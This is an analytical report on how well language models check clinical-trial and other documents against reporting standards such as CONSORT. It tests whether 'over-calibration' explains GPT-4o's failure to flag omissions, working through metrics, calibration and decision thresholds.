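# Over-calibration in language models: reluctance to say that something is missing, and its cost in compliance checking

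## Checking a document against a standard, and counting the errors

Compliance checking means comparing a document with a standard that lists what the document must contain. Medical journals check trial reports against reporting guidelines, and banks check loan applications against their lending rules. The work is slow and takes expertise, so researchers and companies have begun to use large language models for parts of it. Several studies have found models that are good at confirming that a required item is present but much worse at pointing out that one is missing.

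Suppose a clinical trial compares a new drug with a placebo. According to the trial report, a computer generated a random list of who would get which, and numbered, sealed envelopes kept the list hidden. The report does not name the person who opened the envelopes and assigned the patients. The guideline for such reports is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), and item 10 of its 2010 edition asks authors to state who generated the random sequence, who enrolled the participants and who assigned them to treatments. A checker, human or machine, should therefore find that the report does not meet item 10.

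Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that the item matters because someone who enrols patients and can also see the list could steer particular patients towards one treatment, however good the random sequence is. They cite a sample of medical journals in which 63% of trial reports gave too little information to tell whether the person who generated the sequence also allocated the patients. Such omissions are common. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT*, He, Bian and colleagues (2025) had experts label 150 trial reports, and 87.3% failed item 10.

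### What the text says and what it ought to say

This kind of comparison is a prescriptive check. The standard specifies what the document must contain, so an omission is itself a fault. A descriptive reading only reports what the document contains, not what it should contain. A summary of the imaginary drug trial could mention the computer's list and the envelopes, leave out the question of who assigned the patients, and still be a good summary, but it would fail as a check.

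In a prescriptive check, the checker starts instead from the requirement, searches the whole document for relevant text, and decides whether that text is enough. If there is no such text, its absence is the finding. A checker can support a verdict of "compliant" by quoting the sentence that satisfies the rule, but it has no sentence to quote for an omission, so a verdict of "non-compliant" then rests on the standard and a reading of the whole document.

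The verdict is about the report, not the trial. Hopewell and colleagues note that some trials concealed the list properly even though their reports don't say how, because researchers found the procedure in the trial protocols. Those reports still break the reporting rule. As the statistician Douglas Altman put it, "Readers should not have to infer what was probably done". A checker that infers from the quality of the journal that the trial was probably run properly may well be right about the trial, but it hasn't checked whether the report describes the procedure.

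The verdict also depends on the edition of the standard. Under the previous edition of CONSORT, a report had to state who enrolled the patients and who assigned them to treatments. Under the 2025 revision, it must instead state whether those people had access to the random sequence. A report that says only that they had no access would satisfy the new item and could still fail the old one.

### The labels a checker can choose from

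He and colleagues used three labels. "Compliant" means that the report clearly covers everything the item requires. "Non-compliant" means that the report omits this information or gives it incompletely. "Not applicable" is for items that have no bearing on the study, such as those on blinding (keeping people unaware of who gets which treatment) in a trial that didn't use it.

Other studies use different answer categories, and the differences matter most when a document doesn't mention what the standard asks for. Kataoka, So and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models for automated PRISMA 2020 adherence checking*, allowed only yes or no when they tested models on PRISMA, the equivalent checklist for systematic reviews. A prompt in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models* (2025) offers yes, no, "not applicable" and "unclear",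 the last for cases where the context needed for an answer is missing. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, built a prototype for an Austrian bank. It counts a rule as "compliant" when the rule does not apply, and has separate labels for missing information and for cases that need a human. It labelled a missing industry risk analysis as non-compliant, while a missing figure that a rule needs for a comparison belongs under missing information.

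A fourth common label is "no evidence". Roman, Rafferty and Devereux (2026), in *CTRAG*, used it in a system that checks company documents against 240 regulatory questions. The model receives only the passages that a search retrieves, so "no evidence" can mean that the documents don't contain the information or that the search missed the right page. In the final version, Roman and colleagues counted every "no evidence" as non-compliant, reasoning that a company that met the rule would normally have documented it. Before this change, the system using OpenAI's GPT-4 caught 55% of the items labelled non-compliant. Afterwards it caught 85% of a larger class that included the undocumented items, although the model's answers were the same. Much of a checker's apparent skill can therefore come from how the labels classify missing evidence.

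### One hundred invented items

To illustrate the usual measures, suppose a checker goes through 100 requirements. Human experts have labelled 70 compliant, 30 non-compliant and none "not applicable". The checker flags 19 as non-compliant and passes the other 81.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly non-compliant | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Truly compliant | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Total | 19 | 81 | 100 |

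The checker is right on 12 + 63 = 75 of the 100 items, an accuracy of 75%. Its *recall on non-compliant items*, the share of them that it flags, is 12 of 30, or 40%. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 12 of 19, or 63%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of compliant items that it flags, is 7 of 70, or 10%. Those seven false alarms make up 37% of its flags, so a checker with a low false-alarm rate can still waste a good deal of a reviewer's time.

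The *F1 score* combines precision and recall through their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

This gives 0.49 for the non-compliant items. The same calculation works for the compliant items, with "passed" in place of "flagged": precision is 63 of 81, recall is 63 of 70, and F1 is 0.83. *Macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores of the classes, here 0.66, so it gives the 30 non-compliant items as much weight as the 70 compliant ones. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under this name. The second averages the precisions and the recalls before combining them, which gives 0.68 on this table. The two results can differ by as much as 0.5.

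*Cohen's kappa* asks how far the agreement between two raters exceeds what chance would produce. Statisticians devised it for human raters, and it fits a checker if one treats the checker and the true labels as two annotators, as *We Need to Talk About Classification Evaluation Metrics in NLP* (2024) explains. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To get $P_e$, imagine that the checker flags 19% of items at random and that the experts condemn 30% at random. They would agree on a fault in 0.19 × 0.30 of cases and on a pass in 0.81 × 0.70, which comes to 0.624 in all. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.624) / (1 − 0.624), or 0.34. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

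A checker that always answers "compliant" would be right on all 70 compliant items. Its accuracy would be 70%, only five points below the real checker's, and its F1 on compliant items would be 0.82, against the real checker's 0.83. But its recall on non-compliant items would be zero. Its kappa would also be zero, because its agreement with the experts would be no better than the 70% expected by chance, which is how often the experts themselves answer "compliant". High accuracy and a high score on compliant items are therefore easy to get where most items are compliant, and neither is evidence that a checker can find a fault.

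### Moving the threshold or telling the cases apart

Suppose next that the checker scores each item by estimating the probability that it is faulty, and flags the items that score above a cut-off, called the decision threshold. The rubber stamp behaves like a checker whose threshold is above every score.

Two changes can help a checker catch more faults. Lowering the threshold leaves the checker's scores unchanged but makes it flag items with lower scores. It might then catch 21 of the 30 faults, but raise 21 false alarms instead of 7. Improving discrimination means that faulty items get higher scores than sound ones more reliably. A checker with better discrimination might catch the same 21 faults and still raise only 7 false alarms.

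| | Faults caught (of 30) | False alarms (of 70) | Accuracy | Precision | F1 on faults | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "compliant" | 0 | 0 | 70% | undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Original checker | 12 | 7 | 75% | 63% | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Same checker, lower threshold | 21 | 21 | 70% | 50% | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Better discrimination | 21 | 7 | 84% | 75% | 0.72 | 0.61 |

With the lower threshold, the checker finds most of the faults, but its accuracy falls back to 70%, the same as that of a checker that approves everything. Whether finding nine more faults is worth fourteen more false alarms depends on how much harm each kind of error does, which accuracy doesn't measure.

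The usual measure of discrimination alone, independent of the threshold, is the AUC, or "area under the curve". The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores of faulty and sound items follow bell curves of the same width, the original checker has an AUC of about 0.77 at either threshold, and the better one has about 0.90. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends the AUC for this purpose and treats calibration, the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right, separately.

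Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint stimuli, makes the same split with two numbers that need only the recall $H$ and the false-alarm rate $FA$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(FA)]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a distance on the standard bell curve. The first number, $d'$, measures discrimination and is 1.03 for the original checker, 1.05 after its threshold is lowered, and 1.81 for the better checker. The second, $c$, is the criterion, this theory's name for the threshold. A positive value means reluctance to flag, and lowering the threshold reduces $c$ from 0.77 to 0. Cacioli (2026) stresses in *LLMs as Signal Detectors* that two models with the same AUC can have very different criteria and then need different remedies.

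This happens with real models. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines a test of whether a model calls an outside tool when it should. Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini were about equally good at telling cases that needed the tool from cases that didn't. Their balanced accuracy (the average of the share right on each kind of case) was 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it was needed, while Phi called it most of the time, needed or not.

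A language model that returns only a verdict has no visible threshold to adjust, but it behaves as though it had one, and changing the prompt can shift it. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports experiments that pushed models towards one answer or the other. They moved the criterion reliably in all 14 comparisons where it had room to move, and moved $d'$ in only 3. The criterion and $d'$ are therefore approximately separate in these systems, and the criterion depends on both the model and its prompt.

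### Which class counts as positive

The meaning of terms such as "recall", "sensitivity" and "false positive" depends on which class is positive, and this differs between studies of compliance checking. For Kataoka and colleagues, positive means that the review adheres to the item. They report a sensitivity of 97.3% and a specificity of 33.9% for GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. This means GPT-4o passed nearly all the properly reported items and caught about a third of the deficient ones. A "false positive" in their tables is a deficient item that the model passed. They suggest such "high-sensitivity" models for initial screening, to minimise missed items, but an editor looking for omissions would want the opposite profile, such as that of OpenAI's later GPT-5, which caught 85.7% of the deficient items and wrongly flagged 22.8% of the sound ones. Roman and colleagues count faults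 as positive in their final results, so their recall of 85% is the share of faults caught. Dong and colleagues use "sensitivity" to mean discrimination.

From here on, this report treats a fault as the positive case. "Recall on non-compliant items" is the share of real faults that a checker flags, whatever the original study called it, and "false-alarm rate" is the share of compliant items it flags. If a study treats compliance as the positive case, its specificity is the recall on non-compliant items, and 100% minus its sensitivity is the false-alarm rate.

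He et al. suggested that GPT-4o misses so many non-compliant items because it may be "over-calibrated" to avoid definitive negative claims when a text contains no explicit negative evidence. They seem to mean that the model can tell faulty items from sound ones well enough, but its threshold for flagging them is too high. The main alternative explanation is simpler, that the model is poor at telling them apart.

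## The trial-reporting study that called GPT-4o over-calibrated

The word "over-calibrated" comes from one sentence in the discussion section of the November 2025 paper by He and colleagues. They offer it as a guess at why GPT-4o did so badly at finding faults, but they cite no source for the idea and ran no experiment to test it.

### 150 trials, 37 items, 16 models

The authors work mainly at Sun Yat-sen Memorial Hospital in Guangdong and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Their dataset, RCTBench, holds 150 reports of randomised controlled trials (RCTs) published between 2020 and 2025 in 83 journals. Ten methodologists with postgraduate training in epidemiology or biostatistics labelled the reports. Two of them independently judged each report against the 37 items of CONSORT 2010, and a senior colleague settled their disagreements. This produced 5,550 labels: 3,868 compliant,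 847 non-compliant and 835 not applicable. The average report has between five and six non-compliant items and about as many that don't apply.

Three items account for 308 of the 847 non-compliant labels, more than a third. 131 reports fail item 10, 93 fail item 9, on how the researchers concealed the allocation, and 84 fail item 14a, on the dates of recruitment and follow-up. A model that mislabelled only these three items would look poor at finding faults in general.

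He et al. don't report how often their annotators agreed before the arbiter stepped in. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* (Tsybulnik, Gillette and Heston, 2026) cites an earlier study in which two trained reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.53 on CONSORT's allocation concealment item. A kappa of 1 is therefore not a realistic target for a model.

The 16 models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral. The test was "zero-shot": the prompt contained no worked examples. Each model was told to act as a rigorous expert in evidence-based medicine, read the full text and verify the checklist items one by one. The models did not get the information in figures and tables. If anything, this should have made them flag too many items as missing, since item 15 requires a table.

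Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-R1 shared the best macro-F1, 0.634, with kappas of 0.280 and 0.282. Gemini-2.5-Flash had an F1 of 0.887 on compliant items. GPT-5mini had the best F1 on non-compliant items, 0.385, and most models scored well below 0.350. GPT-5 had the best F1 on "not applicable" items, 0.579. GPT-4o scored 0.166 on non-compliant items and 0.244 on "not applicable" items. It ranked thirteenth of the 16 models on macro-F1, with 0.521, and its kappa was 0.097.

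On this dataset too, a checker that called every item compliant would get an F1 of 0.82 on compliant items, so GPT-4o's 0.887 is only a modest improvement. On non-compliant items, GPT-4o got 0.166, well below the 0.26 it would have got by calling every item non-compliant.

### Scores that do not add up

Some of the published figures contradict each other. He and colleagues define macro-F1 as the average of the F1 scores of the three classes. For GPT-4o to average 0.521 with scores of 0.166 and 0.244 on two of them, its F1 on compliant items would have to be

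$$3 \times 0.521 - 0.166 - 0.244 = 1.153$$

and no F1 can exceed 1. Gemini-2.5-Flash has the same problem. Even if its 0.887 on compliant items came with the best score that any model achieved on each of the other two classes, the average would be 0.617, not 0.634.

Opitz and Burst prove that the second formula for macro-F1 never gives a lower result than the first. Applying it to a model's published macro precision and macro recall therefore gives the highest macro-F1 possible under either definition. The published macro-F1 is above that maximum for all 16 models, so the second formula can't explain the scores either. Six of the models are shown here.

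| Model | Macro precision | Macro recall | Highest possible macro-F1 | Published macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.699 | 0.496 | 0.580 | 0.634 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.700 | 0.496 | 0.581 | 0.634 |
| GPT-5mini | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.598 | 0.633 |
| GPT-5 | 0.677 | 0.553 | 0.609 | 0.617 |
| GPT-4o | 0.549 | 0.400 | 0.463 | 0.521 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.459 | 0.354 | 0.400 | 0.482 |

The kappas have a separate problem. According to He and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Flash was right on 80.6% of items and had a kappa of 0.280. Both figures cannot come from the same pool of 5,550 labels. Passing everything would give an accuracy of 69.7%. To reach 80.6%, the model must have correctly put at least 10.9% of all items into one of the other two classes, so it can have called at most 89.1% of them compliant. That limits the agreement expected by chance to 0.638, and kappa must then be at least

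$$\frac{0.806 - 0.638}{1 - 0.638} = 0.46$$

An innocent explanation may be that He and colleagues calculated a kappa for each article and averaged the 150 results, which could give a figure far below the pooled kappa. In an article with three faults, a model that passes every item agrees with the experts on 34 of 37 items and still gets a kappa of zero. MedBench, the platform that hosts RCTBench, uses similar averaging for at least one measure. *MedBench v4* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2025) defines "macro recall" as the average of the recalls on individual test questions, not on classes. But He and colleagues don't mention averaging by article.

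It also wouldn't explain the macro-F1 column. The ceiling applies within each article, and to the averages if the authors averaged precision, recall and F1 in the same way. The macro-F1 figures must therefore come from a different calculation or contain errors. The paper has smaller mistakes too. It swaps the percentages for the non-compliant and "not applicable" labels, and it describes the models as the state of the art of early 2024, though GPT-5 came out in August 2025.

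Anyone with the labels and the models' answers could settle the matter. He et al. write that the dataset is available through MedBench, but according to Ding et al., MedBench keeps the reference labels on its server and returns only scores. For now, the class scores are safer to use because they are compatible with the published precision and recall, unlike the macro-F1 column.

### Four premises behind one word

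The diagnosis of over-calibration holds only if four things are true:

1. GPT-4o misses most of the items that are non-compliant or not applicable.
2. It misses them when the text contains no explicit negative evidence, such as a sentence admitting that nobody concealed the allocation.
3. It could make the right judgement, but withholds it.
4. It withholds the judgement because its training made it cautious.

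He and colleagues measured only the first, and they don't report GPT-4o's recall for each class. An F1 of 0.166 could come from high recall and very low precision, but only if GPT-4o's flags were less accurate than random ones. If they were at least as accurate as random flags (15.3% correct), GPT-4o caught between 9% and 18% of the non-compliant items, or 77 to 154 of the 847. The lower figure applies if every flag was correct. Both figures assume that the score comes from the pooled labels.

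By the same reasoning, GPT-4o's recall on "not applicable" items could be anywhere from 14% to 65%, a much less informative result. The authors say that GPT-4o missed the vast majority of these items too, and its macro recall of 0.400 supports that claim. Many of the models had a recall above 0.9 on compliant items. If GPT-4o was one of them, its average recall on the other two classes was at most 15%.

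The first premise therefore looks sound, but it isn't specific to GPT-4o. Four models had lower macro recall than GPT-4o, three had lower kappa, and all 16 did badly on non-compliant items. He et al. suggest over-calibration only for GPT-4o, but a quirk of that model's training would not explain why the other 15 also did badly on these items.

The second premise is about things a report doesn't mention. The study didn't isolate these cases, since its "non-compliant" label also covers incomplete reporting. A test of the premise would compare GPT-4o's recall on faults where the report omits something, where it is vague and where it explicitly states a shortfall. The paper doesn't break down recall this way, but the material to do so probably exists, because the annotators wrote a short justification for every non-compliant label.

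A single F1 score cannot show whether GPT-4o withheld judgements it could have made, because that depends on its discrimination. Suppose GPT-4o had flagged 18% of all items at random. It would have caught 18% of the faults and wrongly flagged 18% of everything else, giving a $d'$ of zero and an F1 of 0.166. If instead half of its flags were correct, it would have reached the same F1 by catching about 10% of the faults and wrongly flagging only 1.8% of everything else. Its $d'$ would then be about 0.8. Only in this second case could GPT-4o be called over-calibrated, because it would have some ability to tell faults from other items but a very high threshold for flagging them.

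The published precision is somewhat more consistent with the second checker. With a macro precision of 0.549, precision on the two negative classes averages roughly 0.45, about three times what random labels would achieve. But that average could combine good precision on "not applicable" with poor precision on faults, and the paper doesn't give GPT-4o's false-alarm rate, so the third premise remains a conjecture, though not an absurd one.

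There is no evidence for the fourth. Testing it would require something like comparing the same model before and after the training that supposedly made it cautious. Just before they mention over-calibration, He and colleagues suggest that differences between models may come from architecture, the mix of training data or instruction tuning. Any of these could lower GPT-4o's recall without making it cautious.

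### A prompt that asks only for the faults

The way the study counted misses is also a complication. He and colleagues asked the models for two lists, one of non-compliant items and one of items that don't apply, with a reason for each entry. They told the models to leave out compliant items and scored anything missing from both lists as compliant.

If a model's answer doesn't mention item 9, the model may have found the item satisfactory, had doubts but not reported them, or never considered the item. The answer looks the same in all three cases, but only the second involves caution. An average report has about eleven items to list, so a model could easily miss some through inattention.

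Technical limits could have had the same effect. In their tests on MedBench, Ding and colleagues capped answers at 512 tokens (word fragments) and the input at 2,048. The paper by He and colleagues doesn't report its limits. With similar caps, a list of eleven items with reasons might not fit in the answer, and most of a full-length trial report would not fit in the input.

Listing is also harder for language models than judging. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models either judged one word at a time or wrote out all the words that fit. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested to the largest, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing. The models could identify more of the fitting words than they listed, and leaving words out was their main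 error in listing.

Two changes narrowed the gap between judging and listing. A checkbox-style answer format raised the listing scores by between 0.02 and 0.13. Letting the model reason before answering had a larger effect, and for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 the gap fell from 0.259 to 0.008. This may bear on He and colleagues' ranking, because the top six models are all reasoning models, which can reason in writing before they answer, and GPT-4o is not. Still, spotting a double letter is far simpler than judging allocation concealment, and Chen and colleagues found that reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write tests for code.

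Models may be more likely to miss a fault when a record contains more than one. Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, asked two models to list every rule violation in the records of automated agents, some of which traded on simulated markets. Each record contained zero, one or two violations. In five of six settings, the models were less likely to report the first violation when a second was present. The median drop in recall was 27 percentage points, though only three of the drops remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Recall fell in at least two of the three settings for one of the models, deepseek-v4-pro, even though it reported violations in 98 of 100 faultless records and so showed little reluctance to make negative claims.

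The list format doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's leniency, because GPT-4o was also the most lenient of three models in a study where it couldn't pass an item by leaving it out. Tsybulnik and colleagues had the models score each of the 37 CONSORT items separately, with a justification, on 20 immunology trials. An item earned one point if the report covered it fully, half a point if partly, and none otherwise. GPT-4o gave the trials an average of 80.8% of the available points, compared with 64.4% from Gemini 2.5 Flash and 54.7% from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

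No human experts labelled these 20 trials, so GPT-4o's higher scores may have been the correct ones. The scoring also gave no points for "not applicable", so a model that called an inapplicable item "fulfilled" would look more lenient than one that marked it correctly, even if both were equally good at noticing omissions. The models differed most on why the trial ended (item 14b) and how similar the treatments looked to blinded participants (item 11b), and neither item applies to every trial.

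Two studies that asked models specific questions give a better idea of what GPT-4o can do. On Kataoka and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, it caught about a third of deficient items, which is still a poor result but better than the at most 18% it caught on RCTBench. It did better in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Assessing the Adherence of Randomized Controlled Trial*, in which Jiang, Ying and colleagues split CONSORT and SPIRIT, its sister guideline for trial protocols, into 119 narrow questions. Each question came with a set of possible answers, often including one for information that the article doesn't give. GPT-4o reached a mean F1 of 0.856, compared with 0.764 for always choosing the most common answer to each question.

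The score of 0.856 is a mean over 119 questions, so it does not measure recall on non-compliant items, and it is only modestly above the baseline. But for many of these questions, most of the articles lacked the information, and a model generally reluctant to say so would be very unlikely to score that high. GPT-4o seems to do much better on narrow questions with an explicit "none reported" option than when it is told to list whatever is wrong.

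The problem may start earlier, when the model looks for the relevant passage. In a later study with the same 119 questions, *SPIRIT-CONSORT-ELM*, Jiang, Ying and colleagues (2026) first had a smaller, specialised model pick out the relevant sentences and then gave these to GPT-5, which reached an F1 of 0.822. With sentences picked by human experts, it reached 0.893. On a small sample of ten questions and five pairs of articles, they gave GPT-5 the whole text, as He and colleagues did with their models, and the F1 was 0.476. When GPT-5 had to find the relevant sentences before answering, it scored 0.591. The sample is tiny and the model isn't GPT-4o, but a failed search would produce misses in a full-text test even if the model weren't cautious.

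### Calling an omission "not applicable"

He and colleagues have another explanation for the errors, and they present it with more confidence. The most frequent systematic mistake, they report, was to call an item "not applicable" when the report simply didn't mention it. Item 3b, for example, asks for important changes to the methods after the trial began. Models would note that the article mentioned no such changes and conclude that the item didn't apply, while the experts had marked it non-compliant. (Whether silence on a conditional item like this is really a fault is open to dispute.)

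This fits GPT-4o badly, though it may be true of many models. A model that answers "not applicable" whenever a report is silent will often use the label wrongly, but it should also catch most of the items that truly don't apply. GPT-4o missed the vast majority of those items, according to the study. It therefore probably labelled most of the faults it missed "compliant", which would put them on neither of its two lists.

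The root cause that He and colleagues propose is also hard to reconcile with over-calibration. They argue that models give a descriptive reading when the task calls for a prescriptive check. A model that does this never forms a negative verdict it could withhold, whereas an over-calibrated model would detect the omission but not report it. Both could happen on different items, but He and colleagues offer no way to tell which explanation applies to which misses.

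In one of the errors they describe, models often took a description of how a computer generated the random sequence (item 8a) as proof that the researchers had concealed the allocation (item 9). This error doesn't involve reluctance, because the model draws a confident conclusion from the wrong sentence. Since 93 reports fail item 9, this confusion could account for up to 11% of all the faults in the dataset.

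It is unclear how the study identified this argument in the models' answers. Its error analysis was based on the reasons that models gave for wrong answers, but the prompt asked for reasons only on items that a model listed as non-compliant or not applicable. Models were therefore not asked for reasons when they wrongly passed an item, which is the error that "over-calibrated" is supposed to explain.

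## Calibration, decision thresholds and abstention

He and colleagues also didn't ask the models how sure they were. That makes "over-calibrated" an awkward term, because calibration in statistics is a property of probabilities and can't be measured from verdicts alone.

### What calibration measures

The standard definition comes from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model gives an answer $\hat{Y}$ with a confidence $\hat{P}$, and it is perfectly calibrated if

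$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

where $Y$ is the true answer. If it gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80 of them should be right.

For a checker, the probability that an item is non-compliant is easier to work with. *TCE* (2023) defines calibration for yes-or-no outcomes like this one. Of the items that a calibrated checker scores at 20%, 20% are non-compliant.

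Take 100 invented items again, 30 of them faulty. A checker gives 60 items a 10% chance of being at fault, and 6 of those 60 are. It gives the other 40 items a 40% chance, but 24 of them, or 60%, are faulty. The *expected calibration error* (ECE) groups items by their stated probability, takes the gap between the stated and the actual share of faults in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

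$$\text{ECE} = 0.6 \times |0.10 - 0.10| + 0.4 \times |0.60 - 0.40| = 0.08$$

The *Brier score*, as Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, define it, is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{6 \times 0.9^2 + 54 \times 0.1^2 + 24 \times 0.6^2 + 16 \times 0.4^2}{100} = 0.166$$

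Zero is the best possible result on both measures.

The ECE doesn't show the direction of the error, so *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) pairs it with signed quantities such as stated confidence minus accuracy. This checker is 60% confident that each of the 40 items is compliant, but only 40% of them are. It is therefore over-confident about compliance by 20 points and under-confident about faults by the same amount. Evidence that a model is over-confident in its verdicts is thus consistent with it underestimating faults.

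### A calibrated checker that flags nothing

About 15% of the items in RCTBench are non-compliant. A checker that gave every item a 15% chance of being non-compliant, without reading any report, would therefore be calibrated overall. With a threshold of 50%, however, it would flag nothing, and its recall on non-compliant items would be zero.

The equivalent checker would give each of the 100 invented items a score of 30%. The table compares it with the checker from the worked example, before and after someone corrects the latter's 40% scores to 60%.

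| Stated chance of a fault | ECE | Brier score | AUC | Faults caught at a 50% threshold | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| 10% or 40% | 0.08 | 0.166 | 0.79 | 0 of 30 | 0 |
| 10% or 60% (corrected) | 0 | 0.150 | 0.79 | 24 of 30 | 16 |

The uninformative checker has a better ECE than the one that can partly tell faulty items from sound ones. The Brier score ranks them the other way round because it also rewards discrimination. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) makes the more general point that a model can be far from the true classifier and still be calibrated.

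The 15% checker is calibrated only across the dataset as a whole. It gives item 10 a 15% chance of failure, although 87% of the reports fail it. A checker could instead give each checklist item its own failure rate, still without reading any reports. Items 10, 9 and 14a have failure rates above 50%, and flagging just those three in all 150 reports would catch 308 of the 847 faults, with 142 false alarms. The F1 on non-compliant items would be 0.47, compared with 0.385 for the best of the 16 models. The comparison somewhat favors this checker, because its failure rates come from the answer key. Even so, a checker can be calibrated and outscore every tested model without reading any reports.

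### Can a model be over-calibrated?

A model can't literally be over-calibrated, because calibration error can't fall below zero. The closest example is the 15% checker, whose numbers are accurate but useless because it discriminates poorly. A checker can be perfectly calibrated and still catch most of the faults, as the last row of the table shows.

He and colleagues presumably meant something else. Suppose a trial report doesn't say who assigned the patients, and a well-informed checker would put the chance of a fault at 70%. There are at least three ways a model could detect the problem and still not report it.

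The model might be under-confident in negative claims and put the chance of a fault at 30% when it is much higher. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives a medical example. Dividing every prediction of a prostate cancer model by ten would leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. But a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4%, and would probably decline a biopsy. If a compliance model were under-confident in this way, far more than 30% of the items it scored at 30% would turn out to be faulty. Correcting its scores against a set of labelled documents would raise recall.

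Alternatively, the model might assign a 70% probability that an item is missing but flag only items above 90%. Its scores would be well calibrated but its threshold would be too high, and many of the items it passed would have scores above 50%. Lowering the threshold would help, but recalibration would change nothing.

The third possibility is hedging, in which the model has a high score for the fault but describes it vaguely. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) distinguishes between qualifying a claim ("Possibly the largest city in the US is Los Angeles") and making a less precise claim that is more likely to be true. A checker could write that the report is "possibly non-compliant", or that it "gives limited detail on randomisation". The second remark would be true of many reports that satisfy item 10, so an editor couldn't do much with it. If a model is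 hedging, high scores should appear next to vague verdicts, and faults should appear in its comments but not in its final labels. RCTBench left little room for this, because an entry counted as a flag even if the model hedged in the reason for it. Hedging could cause a miss only if the model left the item off the list.

If the problem is instead poor discrimination, the omission will get about the same score as many sound items, and neither recalibration nor a lower threshold will catch it without many false alarms.

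Verdicts alone can't show whether a checker is under-confident or has a high threshold. A checker that halves every probability and flags above 40% gives the same verdicts as one that leaves them alone and flags above 80%. To tell these apart, researchers need scores, which they can get by asking the model to state its confidence or by reading the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* found gaps of 25 to 60 percentage points between the two kinds of score on the same questions from a hard multiple-choice test.

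Jeon and Lee (2025), in *A Multi-faceted Analysis of Cognitive Abilities*, collected the confidence that two Google models stated on CONSORT items for 50 trial reports. But they kept only the 572 report-item pairs for which experts had found relevant text. The over-confidence they report therefore can't show how sure the models would have been about an omission.

Outside compliance checking, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o and three other models 1,000 four-option factual questions, first without and then with the option to abstain. A model's confidence in its first-round answer predicted whether it would abstain on the same question in the second round, with an effect roughly ten times that of the other explanations they tested. They also directly altered the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B,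 which abstained less when they boosted its confidence signal and more when they suppressed it. This is further evidence that models behave as though they had a confidence threshold for answering.

GPT-4o's threshold may also be rather high. In another part of the experiment, the models were told to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated level. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of the questions when that level was only 10%. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the model should hardly have abstained at all. This result fits both under-confidence and a high threshold. However, the questions were trivia, and the models were declining to answer, not saying that something was missing.

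### The threshold that the costs imply

Whether a threshold is too high depends on what the errors cost. Let $p$ be the probability that an item is faulty, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Flagging the item risks a false alarm, at an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}}$. Passing it risks a miss, at an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false alarm}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}}$$

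and solving for $p$ gives the rule

$$p > \frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the checker should flag an item when the probability that it is missing is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, and the checker should flag many items that are probably fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example from banking, where it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate.

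Elkan also notes that standard learning algorithms maximize accuracy and so implicitly use a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues show that judging a checker by its accuracy means assuming that both errors are equally bad. They also prove that the cost-based threshold is the best one for a calibrated model, but it is the wrong one for a model that gives a probability of 10% to things that are true 40% of the time.

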